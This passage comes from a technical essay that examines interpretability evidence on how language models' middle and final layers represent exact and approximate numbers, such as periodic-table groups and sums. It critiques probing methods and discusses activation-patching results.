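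In one of the models, Ouro, the early layers of each later pass moved the hidden state out of the output format, and the rest of the pass moved it back. Whether the state is in the output format therefore depends on the layer's position in the block, and the state can reach that format before all processing is finished. This fits the output explanation quite well, because the layers at the end of the block produce the output on the last pass. They have the same weights on every pass, so they may do the same work even when no output is due. This experiment also measured how well the model's states supported an answer, and did not look at neighbouring numbers.

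### Middle layers and other tasks

If the last layers specialise in the next token, their hidden states should be less useful for other purposes. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 embedding tasks, which sort, group or rank texts using hidden states as summaries. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the final layer can become too specialised in what the model was trained to predict.

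*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that performance on embedding tasks peaks in the middle layers, while text generation benefits from the model's full depth.

Some of the embedding tasks involve classification, and the final layers did worse, but this needn't contradict Lei and Cooper's results because the classes differ. Lei and Cooper's probes had to identify the group that the model had just been prompted to name, whereas the embedding tasks concern properties that the model wasn't about to write. A layer that specialises in the next token should do well on the first kind of task and badly on the second.

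Skean and colleagues found a clue to the cause when they tested five image models. In four of them, accuracy at recognising objects rose all the way to the last layer. In the fifth, AIM, it peaked in the middle layers. AIM predicts the patches of an image one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens.

This comparison is evidence against the idea that discrete outputs cause the middle-layer peak. AIM predicts pixel values, which are continuous, while BEiT, one of the four models without the peak, is trained to predict discrete image tokens. If discrete outputs caused the peak, BEiT should have it and AIM should not. Predicting the next item in a sequence seems to matter more. However, these models differ in many ways, and how useful the middle layers are for other tasks is a separate question from how well the last layers distinguish neighbouring numbers.

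### The missing test

None of these studies measures how well a layer separates neighbouring values while varying only the token that comes next. Lei and Cooper have already written suitable questions, so this test would mainly require new classification probes.

The output explanation makes fairly specific predictions about the result. The table gives them for the group number.

| Prompt | Likely next token | Prediction for the final layers |
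|---|---|---|
| "The group of Mg is" followed by a space | "2" | All groups well separated |
| "The group of Mg is" | A space | Little or no improvement on the middle layers |
| "What is the group of Mg?" | "The" | Little or no improvement on the middle layers |
| "Is the group of Mg above 10? Answer yes or no:" | "No" | Groups 10 and 11 well separated, other neighbours less so |

The last prompt is the most informative because it requires the model to use the group number and give a discrete answer, but the answer is the same for groups 2 and 3. If the last layers separate only what the output requires, they need not keep those two groups apart.

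Researchers would have to check that the model has recalled the number. Otherwise, poor classification after a question might mean only that recall comes later, when the model writes its reply. They could check this with a regression probe on the middle layers, where a high R² would show that the rough value is already available. If classification of the group then still rose to nearly 1.0 when the next token was "The" or a space, the need to choose that token could not explain the rise.

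## Later layers may turn an approximate value into an exact one

Such a rise would suggest instead that the model has only an estimate of the number at layer 40 and that later layers turn it into an exact value, much as a person adding 36 and 59 might think "a bit over 90" before settling on 95. The middle layers would then confuse neighbouring groups because the calculation is incomplete, and the value would become exact even if the model never had to write it.

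This is compatible with the output explanation, which doesn't specify how the model gets the exact value. But the two explanations make different predictions about when neighbouring values should separate.

| Situation | If the output token drives separation | If the calculation drives separation |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs an exact number but doesn't write it | Only differences that affect the answer become clear | All neighbouring values become distinct |
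| One calculation is harder than another, but both answers are single tokens | Separation at about the same depth | Later separation for the harder one |
| The calculation finishes early | Separation still waits for the last layers | Separation well before the token is the top candidate |

One result favours the calculation explanation. Baeumel and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B reached the answers to small sums about ten layers before the answers to larger ones, although every answer was a single token. Arithmetic is a good place to look for more evidence because researchers know exactly what the model has to calculate.

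### A rough size and a last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes "calc: 36+59=". They broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then tracked which features activate others and found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5, as if the model had memorised the single-digit addition table. The model then combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" to produce 95.

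The estimate can be fairly poor without causing an error. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85.

In this case the model reaches the exact answer by adding a second piece of information that is already exact, rather than by gradually improving its estimate. Llama's later layers would need this kind of extra information to correct an estimate.

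If Llama represents an element's group in two similar parts, the errors at layer 40 suggest that the exact part was still missing or weak at that layer.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a related method in GPT-J, which represents numbers as a helix with a line for size and several circles. On the circle with a period of 10, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59 on this circle, start with their angles: 36 is at 216 degrees, the same place as 6, and 59 is at 324 degrees, the same place as 9. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with a period of 100, the same procedure ends at 95.

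GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the logit of the answer. Activation patching supports these roles, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix of the sum fitted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B less well than those of GPT-J, so Llama may use additional methods.

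They also tested whether a line alone is enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

The low score is about what we should expect. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and adding two such numbers increases it to about 2.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the total is within half a unit of the correct answer only about 18% of the time.

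When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, it was usually off by exactly ten, so the last digit was right but the magnitude was wrong. Of the wrong answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that when GPT-J's sum is off by ten, the problem is probably in reading the answer from the helix, because the neurons that raise the logit of the correct answer also tend to raise the logits of numbers ten away. They had first suspected a failure to carry, but when the answer was ten too low, the last digits of the two numbers were not significantly more likely to add up to ten or more. If the problem is in reading the helix, GPT-J's later layers have to select between candidates such as 85, 95 and 105, rather than only translate a finished result.

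### When neighbouring sums separate

Yan measured how well a linear probe could distinguish close sums in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The prompts had the form "Calculate: a+b = ", with a final space, so the sum was the next token. One probe classified sums from 500 to 509. Its accuracy was near chance up to layer 8, improved sharply around layer 16 and was almost perfect from layer 19 of 32. Probes for other blocks of ten, such as 900 to 909, showed a similar pattern.

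With the logit lens, the correct sum first became the top candidate between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. Llama had therefore separated 507 from 508 at least four layers before that, and usually about eleven. We would expect this if neighbouring values separate when the calculation is complete.

By layer 19, probes detected almost perfectly whether each column produced a carry, and most then became somewhat less accurate. The model never writes a carry, but the carry was easiest to read when the model needed it.

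One of Yan's results seems to contradict this timing. Probes for the individual digits of the sum became reliably accurate only after about layer 28, but a hidden state that separates 507 from 508 must also separate a last digit of 7 from one of 8, at least within that block.

Yan interprets the digits as a later stage, in which the model forms a more abstract representation of the result. The difference could also come from the probes. The digit probes needed to work for all three-digit sums, so they had to detect a final 7 in both 127 and 907. They also had only 1,000 problems, compared with 4,000 for each block of ten sums. Yan acknowledges that neither the probes nor the logit lens shows what the model uses.

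### Rounding a carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that models calculate a carry by rounding an approximate value. They tested Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't reached yet.

For any digit of the answer, let r be the sum of the digits in its own column, and let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the sums of the columns to its right. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential as

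Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number, and the correct digit is the last digit of r plus the carry. Their hypothesis is that the model has only a noisy estimate of Φ:

model's carry = Φ + ε, rounded down

The error ε follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ.

One of their examples uses longer numbers:

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 = 1,315,288,899,060

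The model answered 1,315,289,000,060. Its first six digits were right, but the seventh was 9 instead of 8. The digits in that column are 7, 9 and 2, so r is 18. The columns to the right add up to 7, 18, 17, 20, 5 and 10, which gives

Φ = 0.7 + 0.18 + 0.017 + 0.002 + 0.00005 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.899

Φ rounds down to a carry of 0, so the digit should be the last digit of 18, which is 8. The model wrote 9, so it must have used a carry of 1. According to the rounding account, it overestimated Φ by at least 0.101, which brought its estimate up to 1.

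Wen and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.05 for the ten-digit problems. With that much noise, the probability of an error in this column depends strongly on Φ:

| Φ | Correct digit | Most likely wrong digit | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 7 or 9 | Practically zero |
| 0.899 | 8 | 9 | 2% |
| 0.98 | 8 | 9 | 34% |
| 1.02 | 9 | 8 | 34% |

The digit is wrong by one because a small error in Φ can cross only one whole number. In the experiment, wrong digits were most common when Φ was near a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. At the position Wen and colleagues studied most closely, 93% of wrong digits were off by one. The estimate of σ rose from 0.05 to 0.12 when the model added four numbers, and to 0.25 when it added five. With a σ of 0.25, even a Φ of 0.899 would give a wrong digit about a third of the time.

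The carry seems to be the weak part of the calculation. Wen and colleagues corrected the model's digits using two probes, one for the column sum and one for Φ, and reached 86.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they used the true carry instead of the probe's, but only to 90.5% when they used the true column sum.

However, the pattern of errors doesn't prove that the model rounds a continuous value. A model that ignored distant columns would also make most of its mistakes when Φ was near a whole number, because that is when distant columns decide the carry. The hidden states provide better evidence. In the final layer, states with the same column sum form a continuous path from one digit to the next, ordered by Φ. Rounding down a regression probe's estimate of Φ gave the right carry 92% of the time.

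Wen and colleagues also changed the digit the model wrote by pushing its final hidden state along this path. States near the boundary between two digits needed a smaller push than states far from it. But the researchers made this change just before the unembedding, where moving a state from the average for "4" towards the average for "5" should change the answer no matter how the model calculated it.

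Probes for the digit were close to chance through layer 23 and improved suddenly at layer 24, the same layer where the error of the probe for Φ fell. If the middle layers formed a rough value that later layers rounded, Φ should have become readable before the digit. Rounding may therefore describe how the model makes mistakes without explaining why its middle layers are less precise than its later ones.

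The logit lens began to find the digit only at about layer 30, six layers after the probes. All three addition studies thus found a delay between calculating the answer and expressing it as a token:

| Model | Answer forms | Output token emerges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (28 layers) | Layers 14–18 | Layers 19–27 |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | By layer 19 | Layers 23–31 |
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | Layer 24 | From about layer 30 |

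If the model recalls an element's group in the same way, a classification probe should do well several layers before the group number becomes the top candidate.

### Exact numbers that the model doesn't write

In all these experiments, the model was about to write the sum or one of its digits. A better test would require the model to use an exact number without writing it. Anthropic's researchers studied a small example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". The features for 4 + 5 helped the model reach the correct answer, 27, so it used the intermediate value 9 without writing it. But the same features also pushed the model towards writing "9", and other features counteracted this. So the model can partly prepare even an intermediate result as an output.

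*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines a longer calculation in the same model. When text has a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. It must count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit, but it outputs only a word or a line break.

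In one of their examples, the maximum width is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. If the next word is "tin", adding it and a space brings the line to 46 characters, so the model should continue on the same line. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51 characters, one over the limit, so the model should start a new line.

The model's first count is much less precise than that. After layer 1, a linear regression probe predicted the number of characters with an R² of 0.985, but classification probes for the counts from 1 to 150 had a typical error of five characters. The two results are compatible because the counts cover such a wide range.

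The character count lies along a curve that occupies about six dimensions of the hidden state, and the line width lies along a similar curve. An attention head can rotate one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset, so that it responds most strongly when a particular range of characters remains. Several heads do this with different offsets, each covering a fairly broad range, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The model then represents this space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

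To check that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count's representation in the early layers with the average one for a different count. This changed whether the model started a new line. Removing the count greatly affected predictions only where a line break came next.

A language model can thus make a rough number more precise without writing it. But later layers may still be sharpening whichever distinctions the next token depends on. A line break may depend on whether eight or nine characters remain, but rarely on whether 40 or 41 do. If later layers separated 40 from 41 as well as they separate eight from nine, the output would be a much less likely explanation for the precision.

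Training to predict line breaks is enough to produce an ordered representation of numbers. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a small model trained only on this task began to predict line breaks accurately when a curve representing the character count emerged in its hidden state. Removing the part of the hidden state containing the curve had no effect early in training, but the model later came to depend on it.

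### Odd, even and prime numbers

Some yes/no questions require an exact value. If a model represents a number only as "about 12", it can't determine whether the number is even, because the number could be 11, 12 or 13.

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared how Qwen2.5-Math represents size and parity (whether a number is odd or even). They took hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 from three quarters of the way through the model, using sentences such as "The set of odd numbers includes three". A regression gave the direction for size, and the difference between the average odd and even states gave the direction for parity. The angle between these two directions was 88.8 degrees, while the angle between the directions for size and primality was 68.8 degrees.

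The directions for size and parity are nearly 90 degrees apart, so a change in parity hardly affects a number's position along the size direction. A layer could therefore represent size well and parity poorly, or the reverse. But the angles may largely reflect the numbers themselves. From 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, so size and parity are unrelated. The primes average 4.25 and the composite numbers 6.75, so size and primality are related. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions also tend to be almost perpendicular.

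Zhang, Lin and Chen (2026), in *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic*, followed such distinctions through the layers of Qwen2.5. They asked whether each number from 1 to 200 was large, odd or prime. For each number, they measured how the question changed the hidden state relative to a prompt that involved no such judgment. They then removed the part of this change that all numbers shared and the part that lay along the original state.

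They compared the direction of what remained for every pair of numbers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For parity, the average was 0.58 for numbers in the same class and −0.24 for numbers in different classes, so the question pushed odd and even numbers apart.

The changes for different classes were most strongly opposed at layer 19 for size, layer 24 for parity and layer 21 for primality, and the opposition weakened towards the output. This fits better with a model that first determines the class and then translates it into a word. If the classes were separated only to prepare the answer, we might expect the separation to be strongest at the end. However, a linear probe may separate the classes just as easily when the opposition is weaker.

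The separations also don't peak in order of difficulty. Primality seems harder than parity, but its separation peaked three layers earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that primes are too irregular for a single direction to separate them well. The model may also have memorised which numbers up to 200 are prime.

Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the component that distinguished the classes, and accuracy on parity fell from 100% to 38.57%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They suggest that without this component the model confuses each number with its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. But they chose what to subtract according to each number's correct class, so the subtraction may also have pushed some numbers into the wrong class.

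In both parity studies, the prompt contained the numbers, and a number's last digit determines whether it is odd, so the models did not need to work out an exact value from an estimate. The studies show how a model can add a sharp distinction to an ordered representation of size, but not how it could turn an approximate value into an exact one.

### When the number is a recalled fact

The periodic-table prompts involve no obvious calculation. A Llama model has learned from its training text that magnesium is in group 2, and it might retrieve this fact in a single step. The hidden state would then go from containing no information about the group to containing the exact value, without an estimate in between.

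But recall can involve calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted the publication year, 1995, by in effect adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. It used the same feature that it uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9, as in 36 + 59. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

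The model still had to recall when the journal was founded, and it represented even this fact in two parts. One set of features indicated a founding year around 1960, and another indicated a year ending in 0. This is only one example from a different model, but it shows that a recalled number can have a rough part and an exact part.

Llama could calculate an element's group from its atomic number. In row 4, the group is the atomic number minus 18, so an atomic number that is off by one would also give a neighbouring group. No study has shown that Llama does this.

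The exact part could also come from chemistry. A model that recognises chlorine as a halogen can infer that it is in group 17, and it can place noble gases in group 18 in the same way. The metals in groups 3 to 12 have no equally familiar family names, so the model might place them only roughly until the later layers. These groups contain 20 of the first 50 elements. A probe that misclassified all 20 and classified the rest correctly would have an accuracy of 0.6, about what Lei and Cooper found in the middle layers. The accuracy for each group would show whether the errors are concentrated there.

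Differences between elements could also show that a model is still recalling an element's group partway through its layers. Carbon and iron are much more common in text than technetium and rhodium, so a model may need fewer layers to recall the groups of carbon and iron. If it does, a probe should identify those groups at an earlier layer, even though all four prompts require a number as the answer.

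The best existing clue comes from Lei and Cooper, who inserted hidden states at layer 20 and often got answers close to the intended atomic number. The later layers may have turned an approximate value into an exact but wrong number, as in the rounding account of addition. Or they may have treated the inserted state as a neighbouring element's and correctly recalled that element's atomic number.

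## The probes may exaggerate the difference between layers

Both explanations assume that the middle layers separate neighbouring values poorly. The evidence is that Lei and Cooper's regression probes did well on those layers and their classification probes did not. But the two kinds of probe differed in their tasks, scoring and amount of training data, so some of the contrast may come from these differences rather than from the model.

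### One error, two scores

Near misses lower accuracy but barely affect R² for group. The table shows how much this could hide for the first 50 elements, if a probe's reading has a normally distributed error and counts as correct when it rounds to the true row or column:

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Accuracy | R² for group | R² for period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.989 | 0.73 |
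| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.992 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

If the error fell from 0.6 to 0.2 between the middle and last layers, accuracy on group would rise from 0.6 to nearly 1.0, while R² would rise by 0.01, too little to see easily on a graph from 0 to 1. Both scores would reflect the same improvement, so there would be no reason to think that the middle layers favour quantities over classes. For period, the rise in R² should be visible.

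The regression probe for Mistral-7B in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* is a more extreme example. Its R² was above 0.998, but it could not identify the larger of two close numbers. Probes that predicted the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers ranked them more accurately in every model. Those probes used readings from the end of the question, where the model may already have done some of the comparing, so the new target may not account for all of the improvement.

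The same study found that accurate classification appears at later layers than accurate regression. This gives Lei and Cooper little independent support, because we would expect the delay even if no boundary became sharper. The regression probes decoded each number at its own last token, while the classification probes predicted which number was larger from the end of the prompt, and a model has to process both numbers before it can compare them.

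### Why smaller errors are not the whole story

Lei and Cooper report that R² was sometimes higher in the middle layers than in the final ones. Their statement covers numerical properties in general, so it may not apply to group or period. If it does, the two probes must be using different information, because both scores would rise together if depth only reduced the error.

Suppose R² for group fell from 0.99 in the middle layers to 0.95 at the last layer. The typical error would grow from about 0.6 columns to 1.3, and rounding the regression probe's output would give the right group only 30% of the time. A classification probe that identifies nearly every group at that layer cannot be relying on the direction the regression probe found.

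The probes could exaggerate the difference if the last layers bend the line into a curve. Classes on a curve can be easy to separate even if no direction puts them in evenly spaced order, as with the circle of answer digits in Gemma 2 2B. The change between layers would then be a real change of shape, but the middle layers might never have confused neighbouring values.

Lei and Cooper found a fit of 0.98 for the number tokens themselves, which is a related reason to expect an imperfect R² at the end. But a linear model with thousands of weights can normally fit 50 points exactly, so the missing 0.02 may come more from the fitting method than from the tokens. Lei and Cooper mention this possibility.

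### Held-out prompts or held-out elements

How Lei and Cooper split the prompts into cross-validation folds could matter even more than the scores. Each element appears in 11 of the 550 prompts. Lei and Cooper could have assigned the prompts to the five folds individually or kept each element's prompts together. Neither their article nor *LLM knowledge representation*, the description that accompanies their code, specifies which they did.

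If the researchers assigned prompts to the training and test sets individually, then for each test prompt about magnesium, about eight of the other ten magnesium prompts would be in the training set. The test prompts would have new wording, but the probe would already have been trained on every element in them. It could classify magnesium correctly by associating it with group 2, without using any order among the groups.

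If the hidden states for each element form a tight cluster, the regression results would be weaker evidence too, because a linear model with thousands of weights can assign almost any value to each of 50 clusters. A high R² would then show only that the layer identifies the element, since random numbers would fit about as well. The evidence for numerical structure would have to come from other results, such as the patching experiment, in which Lei and Cooper calculated each element's hidden state without using that element's own states.

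If the test folds instead held out whole elements, a high R² would be much better evidence of order, because the probe would have to place elements that were not in its training data. But classification by group would become very hard, because groups 3 to 12 have only two members each among the first 50 elements. With scandium in the test fold, for example, the probe would have to learn group 3 from yttrium alone.

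All 11 yttrium prompts share features specific to yttrium, so the probe can't separate those features from the ones common to group 3. In the middle layers, it may rely on the yttrium features and then fail on scandium. Generalising to scandium is easier in the final layer if the model is about to write "3" for both elements, because both states must then favour that token. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth even if the middle layers had already encoded the exact group of every element.

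A regression probe has less trouble with scandium. It learns one set of weights from all 40 training elements, and it can place a group 3 element between groups 2 and 4 without any group 3 examples in its training data. In effect, it learns a single direction from 440 prompts, while the classification probe may have only 11 prompts from which to learn a class.

A shortage of examples can't explain the result for period, though. Row 1 has only hydrogen and helium, but every other row has at least eight elements. Misclassifying hydrogen and helium would lower accuracy by 0.04, whereas Lei and Cooper's probes fell short by about 0.3 in the middle layers.

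The reported accuracies give conflicting evidence about the folds. If each test fold contained ten randomly chosen elements, about four of the 50 elements would on average have no other member of their group in the training data, so the probe could not classify them correctly. Accuracy on group would then average at most about 0.92. The reported value of about 1.0 would require a lucky or deliberately balanced split, which suggests that Lei and Cooper assigned prompts to folds individually.

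The probe's accuracy of 0.6 in the middle layers suggests that it had not been trained on most of the prompts for each element. Lei and Cooper's t-SNE map of layer 50 shows the 11 prompts for each element in a tight cluster, so a probe trained on about eight prompts from each cluster should have classified the rest almost perfectly. However, the map shows prompts about atomic number, and t-SNE can make clusters look tighter than they are.

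The two kinds of probe may not even have used the same folds. By default, scikit-learn, a Python library that researchers often use for probing, gives each fold about the same mix of classes for classification but not for regression. If Lei and Cooper used these defaults, the difference between the two scores would also reflect the different splits.

### Classes along a line

A support vector machine separates two classes, so distinguishing five periods or 18 groups requires combining several of them. One-versus-one training builds a classifier for every pair of classes, 10 for period and 153 for group, and the final prediction is the class that the most classifiers predict. One-versus-rest training builds one classifier per class to separate it from all the others, and the final prediction is the class with the highest score.

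The choice makes little difference when each class stands out in its own direction, but a large one when the classes lie on a straight line. If a layer places the five rows at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 along a line, with no noise, a one-versus-one classifier can put a threshold between any two rows, so it labels every element correctly.

The one-versus-rest classifier for row 3 cannot score row 3 above all the other rows. If its score rises along the line, rows 4 and 5 score higher than row 3, and if its score falls, rows 1 and 2 do. The usual training loss is lowest when the classifier gives every element the same score and classifies them all as "not row 3". The same is true of the classifier for row 4, so only the software's tie-breaking rule distinguishes the two rows.

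For the first 50 elements, the best possible results on such a line are:

| Property | R² of regression | One-versus-one accuracy | One-versus-rest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Group | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |

The accuracy for period assumes that the tie between rows 3 and 4 is resolved as row 4, which has more elements. If it is resolved as row 3, accuracy drops to 0.60. Lei and Cooper's result of about 0.7 for the middle layers lies between the two. The errors in this example also fall next to the correct row, as most errors did in their confusion matrix. A perfectly precise line could therefore produce what looks like a blurred boundary.

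The group results show that this can't be the full explanation. On a pure line, a one-versus-rest classifier would get at most 13 of the 50 elements right (0.26), but Lei and Cooper's classifier scored about 0.6 in the middle layers. If it was a one-versus-rest classifier, it must have found differences between groups in other directions. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and their map of layer 50 shows the groups in a loop, where this kind of classifier can separate them much more easily than on a line.

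If the later layers bent the line further, one-versus-rest accuracy would rise and R² could fall, even if the noise stayed the same. Both changes would match what Lei and Cooper observed. Bending would matter much less with one-versus-one training, so a rise in accuracy would be better evidence that neighbouring classes overlap less.

Lei and Cooper don't specify which type they used. Their formula has one list of weights per class, which matches one-versus-rest training. But authors often write this formula for any linear classifier, and scikit-learn offers linear support vector machines of both types.

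The penalty on large weights may also distort the comparison between layers. A linear probe without this penalty could use larger weights to compensate for small hidden states. A support vector machine penalizes larger weights, so multiplying every hidden state by 10 has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times weaker. Hidden states tend to grow with depth because each layer adds to the running sum. If Lei and Cooper used one penalty throughout and did not rescale the states, their probes were less constrained in the later layers. Choosing the penalty separately for each layer would remove this advantage.

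One could also avoid choosing a classifier by rounding the regression probe's output to the nearest row or column and counting how often the result is correct. The regression score and this accuracy would then come from the same weights and folds. A large rise in this accuracy with depth would show that the probe's estimate had become more precise. If this accuracy stayed flat while the classification probe improved, the classification probe would be using something other than position along a line.

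### Probes made of waves

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* faced an extreme shortage of examples because it studied the embeddings that models look up for the tokens "0" to "999" before the first layer. Each number has only one embedding, so a probe tested on 438 can't have trained on another example of 438, and an ordinary classifier can't learn a class that is missing from its training data.

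The solution was to give every number a pattern of sines and cosines that follows from a formula. A later version of the probe, in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, gives the number k the score

score of k = Σ zⱼ · aⱼ · sin(fⱼ·k + φⱼ)

Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state. The probe learns these weights, along with the height aⱼ, frequency fⱼ and shift φⱼ of each wave. It predicts the number with the highest score. Since the probe scores 438 with the same waves as 437 and 439, it can recognise 438 after learning from other numbers.

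In tests on held-out numbers, the original version was nearly always right for most of the models and did better than linear regression with rounding. For the 1-billion-weight Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings show little of the wave pattern.

These probes are still linear classifiers. Each score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so an ordinary linear classifier with suitable weights could make the same predictions. The wave probe does better because it has less to learn, since a thousand classes share a small set of waves. Low accuracy from an ordinary classifier may therefore mean that suitable weights exist but it had too few examples to find them.

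*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, by mostly the same team, applied the method to every layer of six models. The numbers appeared in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and the test numbers were absent from the training data. In most cases the wave probes were more than 90% accurate. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers.

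That doesn't refute the blur Lei and Cooper describe, because the numbers were already in the prompt. At the end of "The group of Mg is", the model has to recall the group and may not have finished by the middle layers, in which case no probe could read the exact value there.

The team also tested a case closer to Lei and Cooper's by probing the end of prompts that ask for the result of a calculation. The wave probe did at least as well as earlier probes and read the results of multiplications with over 80% accuracy. It also found the results of additions earlier in the network than work with the logit lens had suggested, so some apparent late sharpening can come from a poorly suited method. But depth still mattered when the team later used the probes to correct multiplications and divisions. They chose upper layers, where the probes were right at least 10% of the time.

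Nobody has tried a wave probe on the middle layers of the periodic-table models. It might work despite the small number of groups, since it worked on other short lists. In another experiment, the team left out each month in turn, trained the probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing month. For every model, the probe identified 11 of the 12 months and, in the same kind of test, 6 of the 7 days of the week, missing only the first item of each list. It did worse on the words for one to ten, getting five to eight right.

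If such a probe predicted group with accuracy near 1.0 at layer 40, for elements entirely held out of training, the blur would come largely from the original classifier. A failure would be weaker evidence, since the model might arrange the groups in some other way.

Training probes on a few sentence templates can mislead in the opposite direction. Wave probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences, while those trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. Similarly, in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a regression probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. Lei and Cooper's probes used 11 templates, all direct prompts for the property, so their scores may overstate how general the encoding is at any layer.

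### Shuffled labels

Researchers can use a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, to check how much a probe achieves by memorising. They give the examples arbitrary labels and train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, its score on the real labels is little evidence that the layer encodes the property.

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* included two such checks. The probes' accuracy was zero when the team replaced the embeddings with random vectors or shuffled which embedding belonged to which number. Memorising could not help the probes, because the team tested them on numbers left out of their training.

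For the periodic table, a good control would shuffle the group labels among the elements but give each element the same label in all 11 of its prompts. Magnesium, for example, might be labelled group 9 every time. If whole elements are held out for testing, no probe should do better than chance. If prompts are instead assigned individually to the training or test set, the probe's accuracy would measure how well it can recognise an element and recall an arbitrary label.

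If accuracy on the shuffled groups also rose from about 0.6 in the middle layers to 1.0 at the end, the later layers would have made individual elements easier to recognise, and the original result would not be evidence about the boundaries between groups in particular. If the probe did far worse on the shuffled groups than on the real ones in the middle layers, its accuracy on the real groups there would have to come partly from what elements of the same group have in common.

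The article shows a random baseline for regression but none for classification. The regression baseline also depends on how Lei and Cooper assigned the random values. If they gave each prompt its own value, the same element would have 11 different values, and the baseline would be low even if the probe could easily memorise one value per element.

A different shuffle, which keeps the members of each group together but changes the groups' numbers, would test for order. Group 1 might become 11, for example, and group 2 might become 5. A classification probe should score exactly as before, since it uses the numbers only as labels. A regression probe would no longer benefit from near misses, because mistaking one group for its neighbour could now produce an error of ten columns. If the middle layers have an ordered but blurred arrangement, R² should fall sharply there and much less in the final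 layers, where the groups are easy to separate.

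## Which number representations the model uses

A probe can pass all these controls and still decode information that the model doesn't use, so researchers also edit hidden states, with activation patching and similar methods. Their findings about which layers matter seem to conflict, mostly because they edited the states of different tokens.

### Rebuilding an element from a spiral

Lei and Cooper tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could give an element's atomic number from an artificial hidden state. They first chose a geometric arrangement in which every element has a position, such as a line or a spiral. They then left out one element and built a hidden state for it from the other 49:

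1. They fitted a linear map from the 49 hidden states to the elements' positions in the arrangement.
2. They averaged the 49 hidden states and used the map to find the position of the average.
3. They calculated the step from there to the missing element's position, converted it back into a change in the hidden state, and added it to the average.

They inserted each artificial state at layer 20, at the last token of the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", and checked which number the model produced. The artificial states for different elements differ almost only in the directions that the arrangement uses, one for a line and three for a spiral. If the model still gives roughly the right number, those few directions carry enough information for it to do so.

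The most successful spiral places an element with atomic number r and group g at

(r cos θ, r sin θ, r), with θ = 2πg/18

Elements in the same column have the same angle, and the spiral widens as it rises. Magnesium (number 12, group 2) is at 40 degrees and aluminium (number 13, group 13) is at 260 degrees, so they are 23.5 units apart. Calcium (number 20), directly below magnesium in the table, is only 11.3 units from it, although their atomic numbers differ by 8.

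The table gives the main results from Lei and Cooper's preprint, with p for the period.

| Arrangement | Coordinates | Answers within 2 of the atomic number | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
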